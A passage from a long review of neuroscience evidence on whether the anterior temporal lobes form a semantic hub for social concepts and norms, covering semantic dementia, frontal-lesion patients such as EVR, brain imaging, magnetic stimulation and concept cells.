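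The scans help to separate the roles of the ATLs and orbitofrontal cortex in semantic memory in general. The analysis included the volumes of both regions, and only total ATL volume predicted the semantic component. Pooling the two diagnoses should make this result more trustworthy, because people with the behavioural variant had about as much orbitofrontal loss as the other group but much less ATL damage.

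The evidence is less clear for norms. The surgical patients had nearly normal norms scores, perhaps because the remaining ATL was enough, as the theory says, or perhaps because norms depend more on the orbitofrontal cortex, which was normal in these patients. People with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia had about the same total ATL loss as the surgical patients without a left ATL (−0.17 and −0.18) but scored four points lower on norms. This comparison doesn't settle the question either, because the people with dementia had damage on both sides and frontal damage as well.

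A group of patients with damage to both ATLs but healthy frontal lobes would settle the question. Surgeons avoid removing both ATLs, so the closest evidence comes from monkeys. In the 1930s, Heinrich Klüver and Paul Bucy found that removing both ATLs left macaques unable to make sense of objects and permanently changed their behaviour, whereas removing one did not. This supports the idea that either ATL can compensate for the loss of the other, but macaques can't answer questions about manners. Frontal damage with intact ATLs is easier to find in people, and it shows more clearly how conduct can fail even when knowledge survives.

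Epilepsy raises a different doubt. Years of seizures may push a function out of the affected tissue, in which case removing that tissue would do little harm because it had already stopped doing the job. Rouse and colleagues give several reasons to think that this had not happened on a large scale:

- This kind of reorganisation mostly occurs when epilepsy starts early in life, and their patients had developed it as adults.
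- In earlier surgical studies, patients who had lost more tissue had larger semantic deficits, which they should not have if the tissue was idle.
- Electrodes placed in the ATLs of epilepsy patients before surgery pick up activity related to meaning, and stimulating the same spots briefly disrupts it.

The age argument does not apply to the study by Rice and colleagues, whose patients were diagnosed at around 15 or 16 on average. Neither study compared the same people before and after surgery. Some reorganisation therefore remains possible, and losing one healthy ATL could do more harm than these scores indicate. The lobe was probably contributing something, given the link with the amount of tissue removed.

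### Is the hub somewhere else, or nowhere?

Snowden, who helped name semantic dementia, does not accept that the disease reveals a hub in the ATL. Snowden and colleagues examined 71 people with the behavioural variant and 32 with semantic dementia. The patients named pictures and matched words to pictures, and a neurologist who had not seen the results rated shrinkage in 15 regions on each side of the brain.

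In semantic dementia, shrinkage at the left temporal pole, the tip of the lobe, was associated with poor naming. Understanding of words was more closely related to shrinkage in the left anterior fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the lobe (correlation −0.62). Patients' errors fit this pattern. Those with more shrinkage at the pole tended to give answers such as "in Australia" for a kangaroo, which show that they still know something about the animal. Those with more shrinkage in the fusiform more often said that they did not know. The researchers conclude that patients lose names when the pole is damaged and knowledge when the damage is further back.

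The evidence for that division is weaker than it may appear. The correlation between word understanding and shrinkage of the pole was −0.46, which narrowly missed the study's threshold for significance. With 30 patients, correlations of −0.46 and −0.62 are hard to tell apart. The pole is also badly shrunken in most people with semantic dementia, so a five-point rating scale has less variation to capture.

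A different comparison in the study avoids this weakness. It used the 15 people with the behavioural variant who were worst at naming. As a group, they did about as badly as the people with semantic dementia on both naming and word understanding. The semantic dementia group still had more shrinkage at the left pole, but no longer in the fusiform. If equal losses of knowledge can occur with unequal damage to the pole, that damage may not be what causes the loss. However, the two groups may have failed for different reasons. One of the 15 was the man who couldn't pick out nine things he had just named, probably because he had trouble following the task.

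Even if the fusiform is the critical site, the theory would still have a hub, only a short distance away. The anterior fusiform is part of the underside of the ATL, and Rouse and colleagues found the closest link between tissue volume and semantic memory there and at the temporal poles. Newer versions of the theory also place the centre of the hub away from the pole.

Snowden and colleagues go further and propose that there is no hub. In semantic dementia, the abnormal protein builds up mainly in the fibres that connect neurons. They think the disease starts in the ATLs but causes profound loss of knowledge only once it has disrupted connections across a wide network. They also argue that damage to a hub should make people confuse similar things, but errors such as calling a tiger a "dog" did not increase with damage to the fusiform. Naming living things and naming artefacts also depended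 on partly different regions.

The hub-and-spoke theory can accommodate some of this. It also describes a distributed network, and its simulations produce uneven losses across categories without separate stores. A very damaged hub should also produce fewer confusions and more failures to answer, so the number of confusions need not rise steadily with damage. But evidence from these patients cannot refute the connection account, because losing the place where information meets would cause much the same mistakes as losing the fibres that carry information to it. Researchers have long had the same difficulty telling a loss of stored knowledge from a loss of access to it.

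### The right ATL and social concepts

Some researchers accept that the ATLs hold concepts but think the left ATL specializes in words and the right in social knowledge. *Network changes associated with right anterior temporal lobe atrophy* (2025) describes the right ATL as a hub for social and emotional information, including the meanings of facial expressions, social concepts and norms. If so, norms would have a more specific location than the hub-and-spoke theory allows.

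The idea comes from observing patients with semantic dementia. When the damage is worse on the right, they often have trouble recognising people and may seem to lose empathy. Thompson and colleagues compared 25 people whose shrinkage was greatest in the right ATL with 26 whose shrinkage was greatest in the left. Changes in personality or behaviour were among the main complaints for 84% of the right-sided group and 42% of the left-sided group. Naming problems were among the main complaints for 36% and 73%, respectively.

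Other differences were smaller or did not last. Loss of empathy was about equally common in both groups at the first assessment (58% and 48%). Trouble recognising people affected 68% of the right-sided group and 39% of the left-sided group at first, but 76% and 65% by the end of follow-up. All but one of the patients had some shrinkage on both sides from the start. Some of the odd behaviour seemed to result from lost knowledge. Several right-sided patients were delighted by the clinic's staff, rooms and even the test pictures, and the researchers thought this was partly because ordinary things had become new to them.

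Rouse and colleagues offer other explanations for the pattern. People with right-sided disease usually reach a clinic later, perhaps because trouble with faces is easier to overlook than trouble with words, and by then they have lost more tissue in both ATLs and the frontal lobes. In semantic dementia, the asymmetry of shrinkage in the ATLs also correlates with that in the orbitofrontal cortex (0.83), so damage to the right frontal lobe might cause changes that doctors attribute to the right ATL.

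The 2024 study found that asymmetry doesn't matter, but it had too few people with mainly right-sided damage to rule out a modest right-sided advantage for social knowledge. Rouse, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural changes in frontotemporal dementia and their cognitive and neuroanatomical correlates*, studied nearly the same patients and report that only three of the 21 with semantic dementia had more damage on the right. The surgical part of the 2024 study had only seven people without a right ATL. Imaging and brain stimulation also suggest that a strip along the top of both ATLs may be more involved in social concepts than in others, but the shrinkage in the patients with semantic dementia was too widespread to test that.

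The best case for a special role of the right ATL comes from research on recognising people. In *Differential aspects of familiar people recognition disorders in right and left variants*, Gainotti (2026) separates the feeling that a face is familiar from knowledge of who the person is, and argues that the two ATLs contribute differently to each. The surgical results partly support this, since people without a right ATL were worse at spotting the famous face among strangers but no worse than the left-sided group at saying who famous people were.

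The evidence for norms is much weaker. People who had lost the whole right ATL scored 19.9 out of 22, slightly better than those who had lost the left, which would be surprising if the right ATL were the main store of social rules. A milder specialisation could still exist, but it would place norms alongside faces, voices and emotions in a region that deals with people in general, rather than in a module for values.

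## Damage that changes conduct but spares knowledge of norms

### Patient EVR

Patient EVR was the comptroller of a home-building firm. According to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, he was also happily married, a father of two and a leader in his community. At 35 he had surgery for a meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain. He lost the orbitofrontal cortex on both sides and the lower part of the inner frontal surface. Part of this area belongs to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), which overlaps with the orbitofrontal cortex. Studies of patients rarely separate the two.

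Afterwards EVR could spend hours choosing a restaurant. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) describes how he compared seating plans, menus and management, drove to each place to see how busy it was, and still could not decide. Against the advice of family and friends, he put all his savings into a business with a man his old firm had fired, and went bankrupt. He also divorced twice in two years and drifted between jobs, according to *Executive function in high-functioning autism*.

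Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described EVR's case in 1985 and coined the term "acquired sociopathy" for it. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* (de Oliveira-Souza, Paranhos and colleagues, 2019) explains that people with developmental psychopathy never learn acceptable behaviour, whereas EVR had learned it and practised it for most of his life.

EVR's intelligence was above average, and so little seemed wrong with him that some people thought he was faking illness. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested whether he had lost his knowledge of social life. Blair and Cipolotti (2000) report in *Impaired social response reversal* that he did well when predicting what would happen next in cartoons of social situations and when interviewed about moral dilemmas. Zahn, Green and colleagues (2017) note in *Frontotemporal lobar degeneration and social behaviour* that he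 also passed a test on the consequences of social behaviour.

EVR therefore kept his value concepts and could still reason about cases, but neither guided what he did. The tests were easier than life in that they described each situation in words and he had nothing to lose. His case is also weaker evidence about morality than the word "sociopathy" suggests, because patients like him are more likely to hurt themselves than to hurt others (Greene and Haidt, 2002), and most of his known failures were failures of prudence.

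Damasio's explanation, the somatic marker hypothesis, is that the body reacts, for example with slight sweating, when someone considers an option likely to end badly, and that this reaction steers them away before they have reasoned it through. In one experiment, patients with ventromedial damage looked at pictures of disasters and mutilation without the usual sweating, though they did sweat when they had to describe the pictures. In another, people drew cards from four packs, two of which paid well but lost money in the long run. Healthy people learned to avoid the losing packs and began to sweat before reaching for one, but the patients did neither.

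### When rewards change

The losing packs look good at first, so a player has to give up an early preference for them. Patients might fail only because they can't do that. Edmund Rolls and colleagues tested this in 1994 with a simpler task. Touching one image brought a reward and touching another brought a punishment, until the outcomes switched without warning. Patients with orbitofrontal lesions made more errors after the switch than patients with damage elsewhere. Those who did worst also behaved most inappropriately, according to their carers.

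Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex can usually learn a fixed link between a stimulus and a reward, but most later group studies confirm that they have trouble when the link is reversed, according to Messimeris and colleagues. In a related experiment, they kept choosing stimuli that stood for a food even after they had eaten their fill of it. Someone with this problem could know that a course of action had gone badly and still repeat it. Rouse, Binney and colleagues (2024) report in *A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia* that such patients understand the rules of these tasks and also know social norms and conventions.

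But bad conduct and trouble with reversals do not always occur together. Blair and Cipolotti studied J.S., a 56-year-old electrical engineer who became violent after an injury to his frontal lobes. He hit nurses without regret, and once kept pushing another patient's wheelchair while she screamed in terror. Yet in the card game he took only 24 of 100 cards from the losing packs. C.L.A., a patient with severe problems with planning and mental flexibility, took 95 from them but behaved normally towards other people.

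J.S., by contrast, had trouble judging when others would feel fear, anger or embarrassment. Asked what the characters in short stories would feel, he answered correctly for 24 of the 28 happy and sad stories but only 1 of the 39 about those three emotions, where healthy people averaged about 30. Blair and Cipolotti suggest that most people refrain from bad behavior partly because they expect it to anger others, and that J.S. no longer formed this expectation. His injury probably included the left amygdala, so orbitofrontal damage may not be the only cause.

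J.S. still knew the rules in the sense that he said moral transgressions, such as hitting someone, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class, were all impermissible. But he rated the breaches of convention almost as serious as the moral transgressions, with totals of 84 and 90 out of 90, whereas prisoners without psychopathy averaged 30 and 78. Most children can tell the two kinds of rule apart by age three. A test limited to whether each act was allowed would not have detected what J.S. had lost.

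Whether frontal damage spares social knowledge therefore depends on what counts as knowledge. In *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, it includes reading other people's nonverbal expressions of emotion. Twenty patients with ventromedial lesions did this worse than healthy volunteers, while nine patients with damage higher up on the outer side of the frontal lobes did not. By contrast, Messimeris and colleagues cite patients with ventromedial damage who recognised facial expressions normally but were less inclined to approach friendly faces or avoid hostile ones.

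### Moral dilemmas and money

People with vmPFC damage also judge some moral cases differently. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a bystander off a footbridge to stop it. The patients are more likely than other people to approve of sacrificing one person to save several, and they lack the skin response that usually precedes such a choice. Early studies suggested that the difference in judgment applied mainly to direct harm, such as pushing, but later work found it for indirect harm too. The patients also give more weight to what happened than to what someone intended, so they would tend to judge a failed poisoning leniently.

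These are changes in value judgement, so frontal damage can affect more than action. They are not obviously a loss of moral knowledge, since many philosophers would defend the sacrifice. They are also compatible with EVR's success in the moral interview, which is scored on a person's reasons rather than their verdict.

Emotional reactions can also change while moral judgments stay the same. Rouse and colleagues describe a study in which patients with behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia resolved moral dilemmas in the same way as healthy people, but had highly irregular emotional reactions to them. These reactions were associated with damage to the uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that joins the ATLs to the orbitofrontal cortex.

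Economic games come closer to measuring conduct, and selfishness alone does not explain how people with vmPFC damage play them. They give less money to strangers, even strangers who are suffering, and return less to a partner who has trusted them with it. But in one study they were more likely than others to cooperate in a game where everyone gains if all contribute but each player gains by holding back. Some studies find that they refuse unfair offers more often than healthy people do, and one finds that they refuse them less often.

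The site of a brain injury does not reliably predict a change in conduct. De Oliveira-Souza and colleagues collected 85 published cases of acquired sociopathy. They also cite people who became sociopathic after damage outside the vmPFC, including in the ATLs and the hypothalamus, and others who did not despite extensive damage to both frontal lobes. Because the survey selected cases by behaviour, it cannot establish how often vmPFC damage leads to sociopathy.

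### Damage in childhood

EVR lived an ordinary social life for decades before his operation. Greene and Haidt contrast patients like him with two people who suffered frontal damage in early childhood. A vehicle ran over one at 15 months, and surgeons removed a tumour from the other at three months. Both had normal intelligence, stable homes and well-adjusted siblings. As they grew up, they stole, lied and assaulted people, and they never expressed guilt.

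Unlike EVR, they also failed tests of social knowledge. They approached moral dilemmas mainly as a matter of avoiding punishment, which is typical of 10-year-olds, and could think of few ways to resolve a conflict. This may be because children learn moral rules partly through reward and punishment, so a child who barely responds to either may never learn them. Adults have already learned the rules. If the hub theory is right, their knowledge depends on the ATLs and can survive the loss of the frontal system that helped them learn it.

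Two cases are not enough to establish this. Both patients also did badly on a planning puzzle, so they may have had a wider problem with learning from feedback. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) describes a possible third case, a 14-year-old boy with a malformed left vmPFC. The survey by de Oliveira-Souza and colleagues also includes him. If the explanation holds, adults can lose valuation and keep their knowledge of norms, even though they needed valuation to acquire it.

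### Knowledge and control

Rouse and colleagues combine the temporal and frontal evidence in a model called controlled social-semantic cognition, which extends the controlled semantic cognition framework to social behaviour. In this model, the left and right anterior temporal lobes hold social knowledge as part of general knowledge, and frontal regions evaluate possible actions, select among them and inhibit the wrong ones.

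One example is a grandparent who hugs a crying child. The grandparent has to recognise the child, understand the tears and know what grandparents do, all of which depends on the anterior temporal lobes (ATLs). Frontal regions weigh the value of a hug and would hold it back if the child were a stranger's. On this model, someone with semantic dementia might hug a stranger's child because they cannot tell that child from their own grandchild. Someone with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia might do it while knowing the child is a stranger's.

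Rouse and colleagues treat the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia as mainly a disorder of control. People who have it usually retain more social knowledge than people with semantic dementia, but they adjust their distance less between strangers and relatives and have trouble stopping an action once they have begun it. Zahn and colleagues cite an interview study in which all 16 patients could describe the consequences of their behaviour, but 12 did not feel "very concerned" about them.

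Strokes that damage the outer side of the frontal lobes can leave people without the control needed to select the right knowledge for a task, but these patients do not develop the apathy and disinhibition seen in behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia. Rouse and colleagues therefore assign the main role in social conduct to the orbitofrontal and medial frontal cortex, which track the value of actions and help people adjust their behaviour when that value changes.

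The model explains how different injuries can cause the same misconduct. Monkeys, for instance, lose their fear of predators after surgeons remove either the orbitofrontal cortex or both ATLs. The model explains less well why people with the behavioural variant scored as badly on the Social Norms Questionnaire as those with semantic dementia. Rouse and colleagues could reply that the disease may spread to the ATLs, and that answering questions also requires control. These replies make the model hard to refute with evidence from dementia alone, so patients with damage confined to the frontal lobes are a better test.

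### Valence and stored events

The hub-and-spoke theory treats the orbitofrontal cortex as the spoke for valence. In a related proposal that Rouse and colleagues discuss, the ATLs represent social concepts and the orbitofrontal cortex tags them with how pleasant or unpleasant they are. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex would then remove part of the meaning of "cruelty". On the control view, by contrast, the person keeps the whole concept but fails to use it when choosing what to do.

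EVR's test results favour the control view, but not decisively, because losing one spoke should leave most of a concept in place. EVR could have answered questions about cruelty from verbal knowledge alone, even if the word had lost its emotional force for him. The two roles are also compatible. Rouse and colleagues point out that a hungry person values a round object more if it is an apple than if it is a cricket ball, so valuation needs input from the ATLs. They also expect information about value to flow back to the hub.

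A third view is that the frontal cortex stores its own knowledge, as sequences of events. The ATLs would hold the meaning of "rude", and the frontal lobes would hold what tends to happen after someone is rude to their boss. The frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, would store the longest sequences.

Zahn and colleagues tested this in 19 patients with features of the behavioural variant, semantic dementia or both. In one task, patients chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, for example whether "courage" or "controlled" was closer to "adventurous". In another, they chose the more likely consequence of an action. For instance, someone who ignores an employer's requests is more likely to end up with a lower standard of living than to suffer a violent attack. Half of these items concerned long-term consequences and half short-term.

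The researchers looked for patients whose scores on two tasks differed by much more than healthy people's scores do:

| Selectively worse on | Compared with | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Social concepts | Long-term consequences | 6 |
| Long-term consequences | Social concepts | 1 |
| Long-term consequences | Short-term consequences | 5 |
| Short-term consequences | Long-term consequences | 1 |

When some patients do worse on one task and others do worse on the other, the pattern is called a double dissociation. It is strong evidence that the tasks rely on partly separate abilities, because if one task were simply harder, all the patients should do worse on it. But in each double dissociation here, only one patient showed the difference in one of the two directions. Also, one of the five patients who did worse on long-term than on short-term consequences no longer stood out once the researchers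 accounted for how likely the correct answers seemed.

Brain scans of 15 patients gave some further support. Those who had lost more tissue in the frontopolar cortex than in the upper part of the right ATL tended to do worse on long-term consequences than on social concepts. The difference in tissue loss accounted for 30% of the variation in the difference between the two scores.

Zahn and colleagues conclude that patients often misbehave because they have lost knowledge of what is appropriate, rather than the ability to suppress urges. Patient EVR is a problem for this conclusion because he passed a test of consequences. Zahn and colleagues suggest that his test may have relied on short-term consequences and well-rehearsed rules, and call for patients with ventral and frontopolar lesions to take the new test. The control view also remains possible, because working out a distant consequence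 may require combining facts that patients still know. But all the tasks had the same two-choice format, so a general difficulty with choosing would not explain why different patients failed different ones.

### One currency for every value?

A person choosing between dinner and a cinema ticket needs a way to compare them. Under the common currency hypothesis, a set of brain regions that includes the vmPFC converts the value of each option into a signal on a single scale. An extended version includes social outcomes, so the same neurons in the vmPFC would register the value of a meal, a sum of money and a fair division. If this is right, a moral value influences a choice by raising or lowering the same signal as any other reward.

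Messimeris and colleagues reviewed group studies of vmPFC damage to see whether the region is necessary for such choices. The damage affects both kinds. Patients are slow to revise the value of rewards, less consistent when choosing between potential spouses, and less reluctant to deal with people described to them as socially deviant. Changes in generosity and moral judgement also fit the hypothesis.

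Other results suggest a more limited role for the vmPFC. Patients with damage there still enjoy winning money and make decisions readily. Their preferences vary more from one occasion to the next, but mostly do not form cycles in which they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Messimeris and colleagues suggest that the vmPFC may influence choices without being essential to them. The studies are hard to interpret because most had about ten patients or fewer, and many of those patients had damage on one side only, so the other side may have compensated. Even if every patient had trouble with both money and fairness, the cause could be damage to two neighbouring groups of neurons, one for each.

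Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, reject the idea of a universal scale. They imagine a university choosing between two candidates. One has a citation score of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, and the other has 40 and 7. The candidates can be compared as researchers or as teachers, but Walasek and Brown argue that there is no exchange rate between research and teaching. Which comparison matters depends on the context, which would explain why people's preferences often reverse when it changes. They also cite evidence that what people will pay to relieve pain depends strongly on how much money they have available, which is surprising if pain and money have fixed values on one scale.

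This is a good argument against a permanent scale, but the brain could still construct a temporary one for each choice. Walasek and Brown also limit their argument to everyday decisions about cameras, flats, jobs and the like, and leave aside rights and human dignity. It is therefore unclear whether people weigh fairness against money on one scale or consider it in some other way.

Neither side of this dispute places the valuation of options in the ATLs. In people, the hub theory can explain how someone knows what fairness is and why that knowledge survives orbitofrontal damage. It can't explain on its own why that person judges a particular division unfair or whether they hand over a fair share, because both also depend on other systems, including frontal ones.

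## Brain imaging, stimulation and concept cells

Disease and surgery rarely damage only one region, so researchers have also looked for the hub in healthy brains. For years, results from their main tool, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), seemed to count against the theory. Most fMRI studies of meaning found no activity in the ATL, while studies of social tasks regularly found it. Some researchers concluded that the ATL specialises in social knowledge, which would make it a likely place for values but not for concepts in general.

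### A blind spot in the scanner

An fMRI scanner tracks changes in blood oxygen through their effect on a magnetic field. Air-filled spaces in the skull distort the field around the underside of the ATL, so much of the signal there disappears and the rest shows up in the wrong place. Standard scans are therefore poor at detecting activity on the underside, where the theory puts the centre of the hub, but they get a much better signal from the top of the lobe, which social tasks activate.

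The choice of comparison can also keep a study from detecting the hub. fMRI studies compare brain activity between two conditions, and some compared a language task with rest. People at rest daydream and talk to themselves, which also involves meaning, so subtracting rest from the task removes part of the activity the researchers want to find.

Binney, Hoffman and Lambon Ralph (2016), in *Mapping the Multiple Graded Contributions of the Anterior Temporal Lobe Representational Hub*, dealt with both problems. They used a type of scan that loses less signal and took pairs of images with opposite distortions, which let them calculate and undo the warping. Instead of rest, they used a task in which people chose which of two numbers was closer to a third.

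In the main task, 19 healthy people chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. Some trials used social words. For example, participants decided whether "ambitious" was closer to "eager" or "lively". Other trials concerned animals, and participants decided, for instance, whether "trainable" went with "ridden" or "poisonous". The remaining trials used abstract words with no social meaning, such as "edition", "version" and "patent". The researchers matched these closely to the social words for how common they were, how easy they were to picture and how much their meaning varied with context.

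The left anterior fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the ATL, was active for all three kinds of word, with no significant difference between them. An area at the top of the left temporal pole was reliably active only for social words, and its response was weaker than that of the fusiform gyrus. Social words produced more activity than animal words across a broad stretch of the left ATL. The difference between social words and the matched abstract words was much smaller, and was significant only when the researchers limited their search to the ATLs instead of the whole brain. Part of the apparent specialisation for social concepts may therefore come from other differences between words like "tactless" and words like "flies".

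With 19 people, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the fusiform responds equally to all concepts. fMRI also averages over many neurons at each point, so separate neurons for "honest" and "edition" could lie side by side and produce the same total signal. Like the results from semantic dementia, this result counts against a separate store for social concepts only at a coarse scale.

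Another possible objection is that the region responds to words in general, whatever they are about. Balgova, Diveica and colleagues (2022) therefore used mostly nonverbal tasks in *The role of the ventrolateral anterior temporal lobes in social cognition*. Their 24 participants judged whether moving shapes were behaving in a friendly or unfriendly way. They also watched an animated film and did a standard false-belief task. For comparison, they matched pictures by meaning, with no social content.

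All four tasks activated the ventrolateral anterior temporal lobe (ATL), the lower outer part of the lobe that includes the anterior fusiform. If the ATL processed only social concepts, the picture-matching task should not have activated it. If the brain had separate social and general hubs, the social tasks should have activated only the top and tip of the lobe. Participants did not have to judge whether an act was right or wrong in any of these tasks, so the results are more relevant to value concepts than to value judgements.

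### Disrupting the ATL

Activity in a brain region during a task does not show that the task depends on that region. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) can test this by sending magnetic pulses through the skull to briefly disrupt the cortex. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) reports that disrupting either the left or the right ATL in healthy people temporarily impairs tasks that involve meaning but leaves other tasks unaffected.

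In *Hemispheric Specialization within the Superior Anterior Temporal Cortex for Social and Nonsocial Concepts*, Pobric, Lambon Ralph and Zahn (2016) stimulated the top of the ATL on each side. Stimulating the left side slowed decisions about both social and non-social abstract words, while stimulating the right side slowed only decisions about social words. The non-social words serve as a control, because pulses that merely distracted people should have slowed decisions about both kinds.

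This is some of the best evidence that the right ATL has a special role in social concepts, but Binney and colleagues point out that it could also mean the left side plays an extra role in processing words of every kind. Damage on the left would then cause such severe language problems that doctors overlook the social ones. That would help explain why patients with right-sided semantic dementia seem to have more social difficulties, even though *The Roles of Left Versus Right Anterior Temporal Lobes in Conceptual Knowledge*, a meta-analysis of 97 imaging studies, finds little difference between the two ATLs.

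Other experiments show that social concepts also depend on regions outside the ATL. Catricalà, Conca and Cappa (2020), in *State-dependent TMS reveals the differential contribution of ATL and IPS*, showed people the label "social" or "quantity" and then a word that did or did not fit it. People normally respond more slowly when the word does not fit. Stimulating the top of the right ATL removed this delay for social words but not for quantity words. Stimulating part of the right parietal lobe, a region known for handling numbers, removed it for both kinds of word.

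Mancano and Papagno (2025), in *Emotional and Social Dimension of Abstract Concepts Meet with Interoception in Right Anterior Insula*, targeted the right anterior insula, which helps people sense the state of their own bodies. Their 25 participants received both real stimulation and a sham version, in which a wooden block kept the coil away from the head. The results suggest that the region is involved in sensing one's own heartbeat and in processing the emotional and social aspects of words. In hub-and-spoke terms, the insula could be a spoke that supplies bodily feeling to concepts such as guilt.

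Magnetic pulses weaken with depth, so TMS mainly affects the top and side of the ATL and is a poor test of its underside. *Frontotemporal network interactions causally support rapid concreteness judgments during reading* (2026) found that stimulating the ventral temporal cortex impaired people's judgements of whether words were concrete. It also implicated parts of the frontal lobes in these judgements, including the orbitofrontal cortex. The theory treats the orbitofrontal cortex as the spoke for valence, but whether a word is concrete has little to do with whether its meaning is good or bad. The region may therefore contribute more than valence to meaning.

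### A graded hub

Anatomy supports the newer versions of the theory, in which the hub is graded. In *A structural connectivity convergence zone in the ventral and anterior temporal lobes*, Bajada, Trujillo-Barreto and colleagues (2019) traced the likely wiring of the temporal lobe in 24 people and compared the connections of each point with those of every other. Connections changed gradually across the lobe, without separate clusters. The ventral ATL was in the middle of this gradient, and its connections were on average the most similar to those of all the other points.

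Murphy, Rueschemeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Fractionating the anterior temporal lobe*, looked for a similar gradient in activity. They trained a classifier to tell words about sound, such as "loud", from words about appearance, such as "shiny". They trained it on brain activity recorded while 19 people heard the words and tested it on activity recorded while the same people read them, and vice versa. Training a probe on English and testing it on French follows the same logic. The classifier succeeded in the ventral ATL, whereas activity at the top of the lobe distinguished spoken from written words.

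Recent studies disagree about how far the ATL is specialised for different types of concept. Muraki, Pexman and Binney (2025), in *Mapping Contributions of the Anterior Temporal Semantic Hub*, predicted before collecting any data that every type of verb would activate the ventral ATL. They analysed scans of 28 people deciding whether words were verbs. Emotional verbs activated the region, as did abstract verbs unrelated to the body, such as "dissolve". Verbs about mental states did not. This may be because people can recognise a verb without thinking much about its meaning, but the other abstract verbs activated the region in the same task.

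In *Characterizing the contributions of anterior temporal lobe areas to semantic language processing*, a conference poster, Fernandino and Tong (2025) report a clearer division. In two experiments with 39 and 40 people, they found four separate areas of the ATL whose activity reflected the meanings of nouns. Three of them, along the top and at the tip of the lobe, responded more to abstract words. The fourth, the perirhinal cortex on the inner underside, responded more to concrete ones. A third experiment, still under way, uses scans that lose less signal in the ATL. The same pattern has appeared in each of its first eight participants, so averaging across differently shaped brains can't explain it.

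A graded hub could produce such preferences, so they do not require separate stores. *In search of different categories of abstract concepts*, a 2021 study, is harder to reconcile with a single hub. It relied on the way a region's response shrinks when it processes similar things in succession. Only two categories of abstract concept produced this effect in the middle part of the ATL, and none did in the upper part. However, a hub that represents each word very precisely might treat two words from one category as quite different, and then its response would not shrink either.

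*Valence as principal dimension of the semantic space in primary progressive aphasia*, a 2025 study of patients, proposes that the ATL mainly binds the sensory features of concrete things, and that the more abstract aspects of words rely on other regions. In corrected scans, the ATL responds strongly to abstract words, which is evidence against this proposal, although a region can respond to a word without being essential to understanding it. If the proposal is right, the hub would be a poor guide to where people store concepts like fairness.

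### A code that changes with time

The hub may also shift from one region to another as the brain processes a word. Farahibozorg, Henson and colleagues, in *Distinct Roles for the Anterior Temporal Lobe and Angular Gyrus*, measured the brain's electrical and magnetic signals while people processed concrete and abstract words. They compared models of how four candidate regions influence one another. Models with one hub fitted best, but the best hub was the left ATL in the first 250 milliseconds and a region of the parietal lobe by 450 milliseconds. The models included only those four regions, so the comparison could not have identified a hub elsewhere.

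Even where the hub stays in one place, its code can change. Rogers, Cox and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence for a deep, distributed and dynamic code for animacy*, studied eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes on the surface of the left ventral ATL in preparation for surgery. As the patients named drawings, the researchers trained 160 classifiers, each on 50 milliseconds of recordings, to tell animals from inanimate objects. From about 200 milliseconds after a drawing appeared, at least one classifier worked at any given time, but those trained on early recordings soon failed. Further back in the temporal lobe, a rise in voltage at a given place indicated the same category throughout. Towards the front, a rise that mostly indicated one category at 200 milliseconds mostly indicated the other by 800.

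A simplified example shows why fMRI could miss such a code. Suppose that animals at first produce activity of 1 in one group of neurons and 0 in another, written (1, 0), while tools produce (0, 1). Half a second later the patterns have swapped:

| | Animals | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Early | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Late | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Average | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The category can be read perfectly from the two numbers at either moment. Averaging them over the whole period, as fMRI does, makes the categories look the same. A classifier trained on the early patterns would misclassify every late one. A probe trained at one layer of a language model could fail at a later layer for the same reason, even though that layer still contains the information.

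The hub-and-spoke simulation in the same study produced this changing code in its hub but not in the layers closer to the senses. However, the voltage at an electrode can include signals from distant regions. In *All spectral frequencies of neural activity reveal semantic representation*, Frisby, Halai and colleagues (2026) used recordings from 18 patients to separate fast activity, thought to come from nearby neurons, from slower activity. The fast activity alone distinguished animals from objects, so some of the information is probably local. A wider range of frequencies did so more accurately and showed the same changing code. These patients only named pictures of things like animals and tools, so it is unknown whether a concept such as honesty also has a changing code.

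### Cells for single concepts

Some patients awaiting epilepsy surgery also have fine wires inside the brain that can record single neurons. Many of these wires are in the medial temporal lobe, the inner part of the temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is mostly separate from the hub. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported neurons there that responded to different photographs of one famous person or place and to very little else. The best-known one responded to the actor Jennifer Aniston. Some also responded to the written name, and researchers later found responses to spoken names too. They called such neurons concept cells. fMRI cannot detect concept cells because neighbouring cells usually respond to unrelated things.

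A more recent experiment gives an idea of how common they are. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients. They first showed each patient 100 to 150 pictures, then chose up to 12 that produced a response and wrote a simple story around them. A total of 339 units responded to at least one picture. After excluding 25 that responded to more than one, the researchers tested whether the others also responded to the written name of what the picture showed:

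| Region | Responded to exactly one picture | Also responded to its written name |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 98 | 31 (32%) |
| Amygdala | 93 | 40 (43%) |
| Parahippocampal cortex | 123 | 15 (12%) |
| Total | 314 | 86 (27%) |

Only these 86 counted as concept cells. Some may not be single cells, because 659 of the 1,415 units combined signals from several neurons that the researchers could not separate. One neuron in such a unit might respond to the picture and another to the name.

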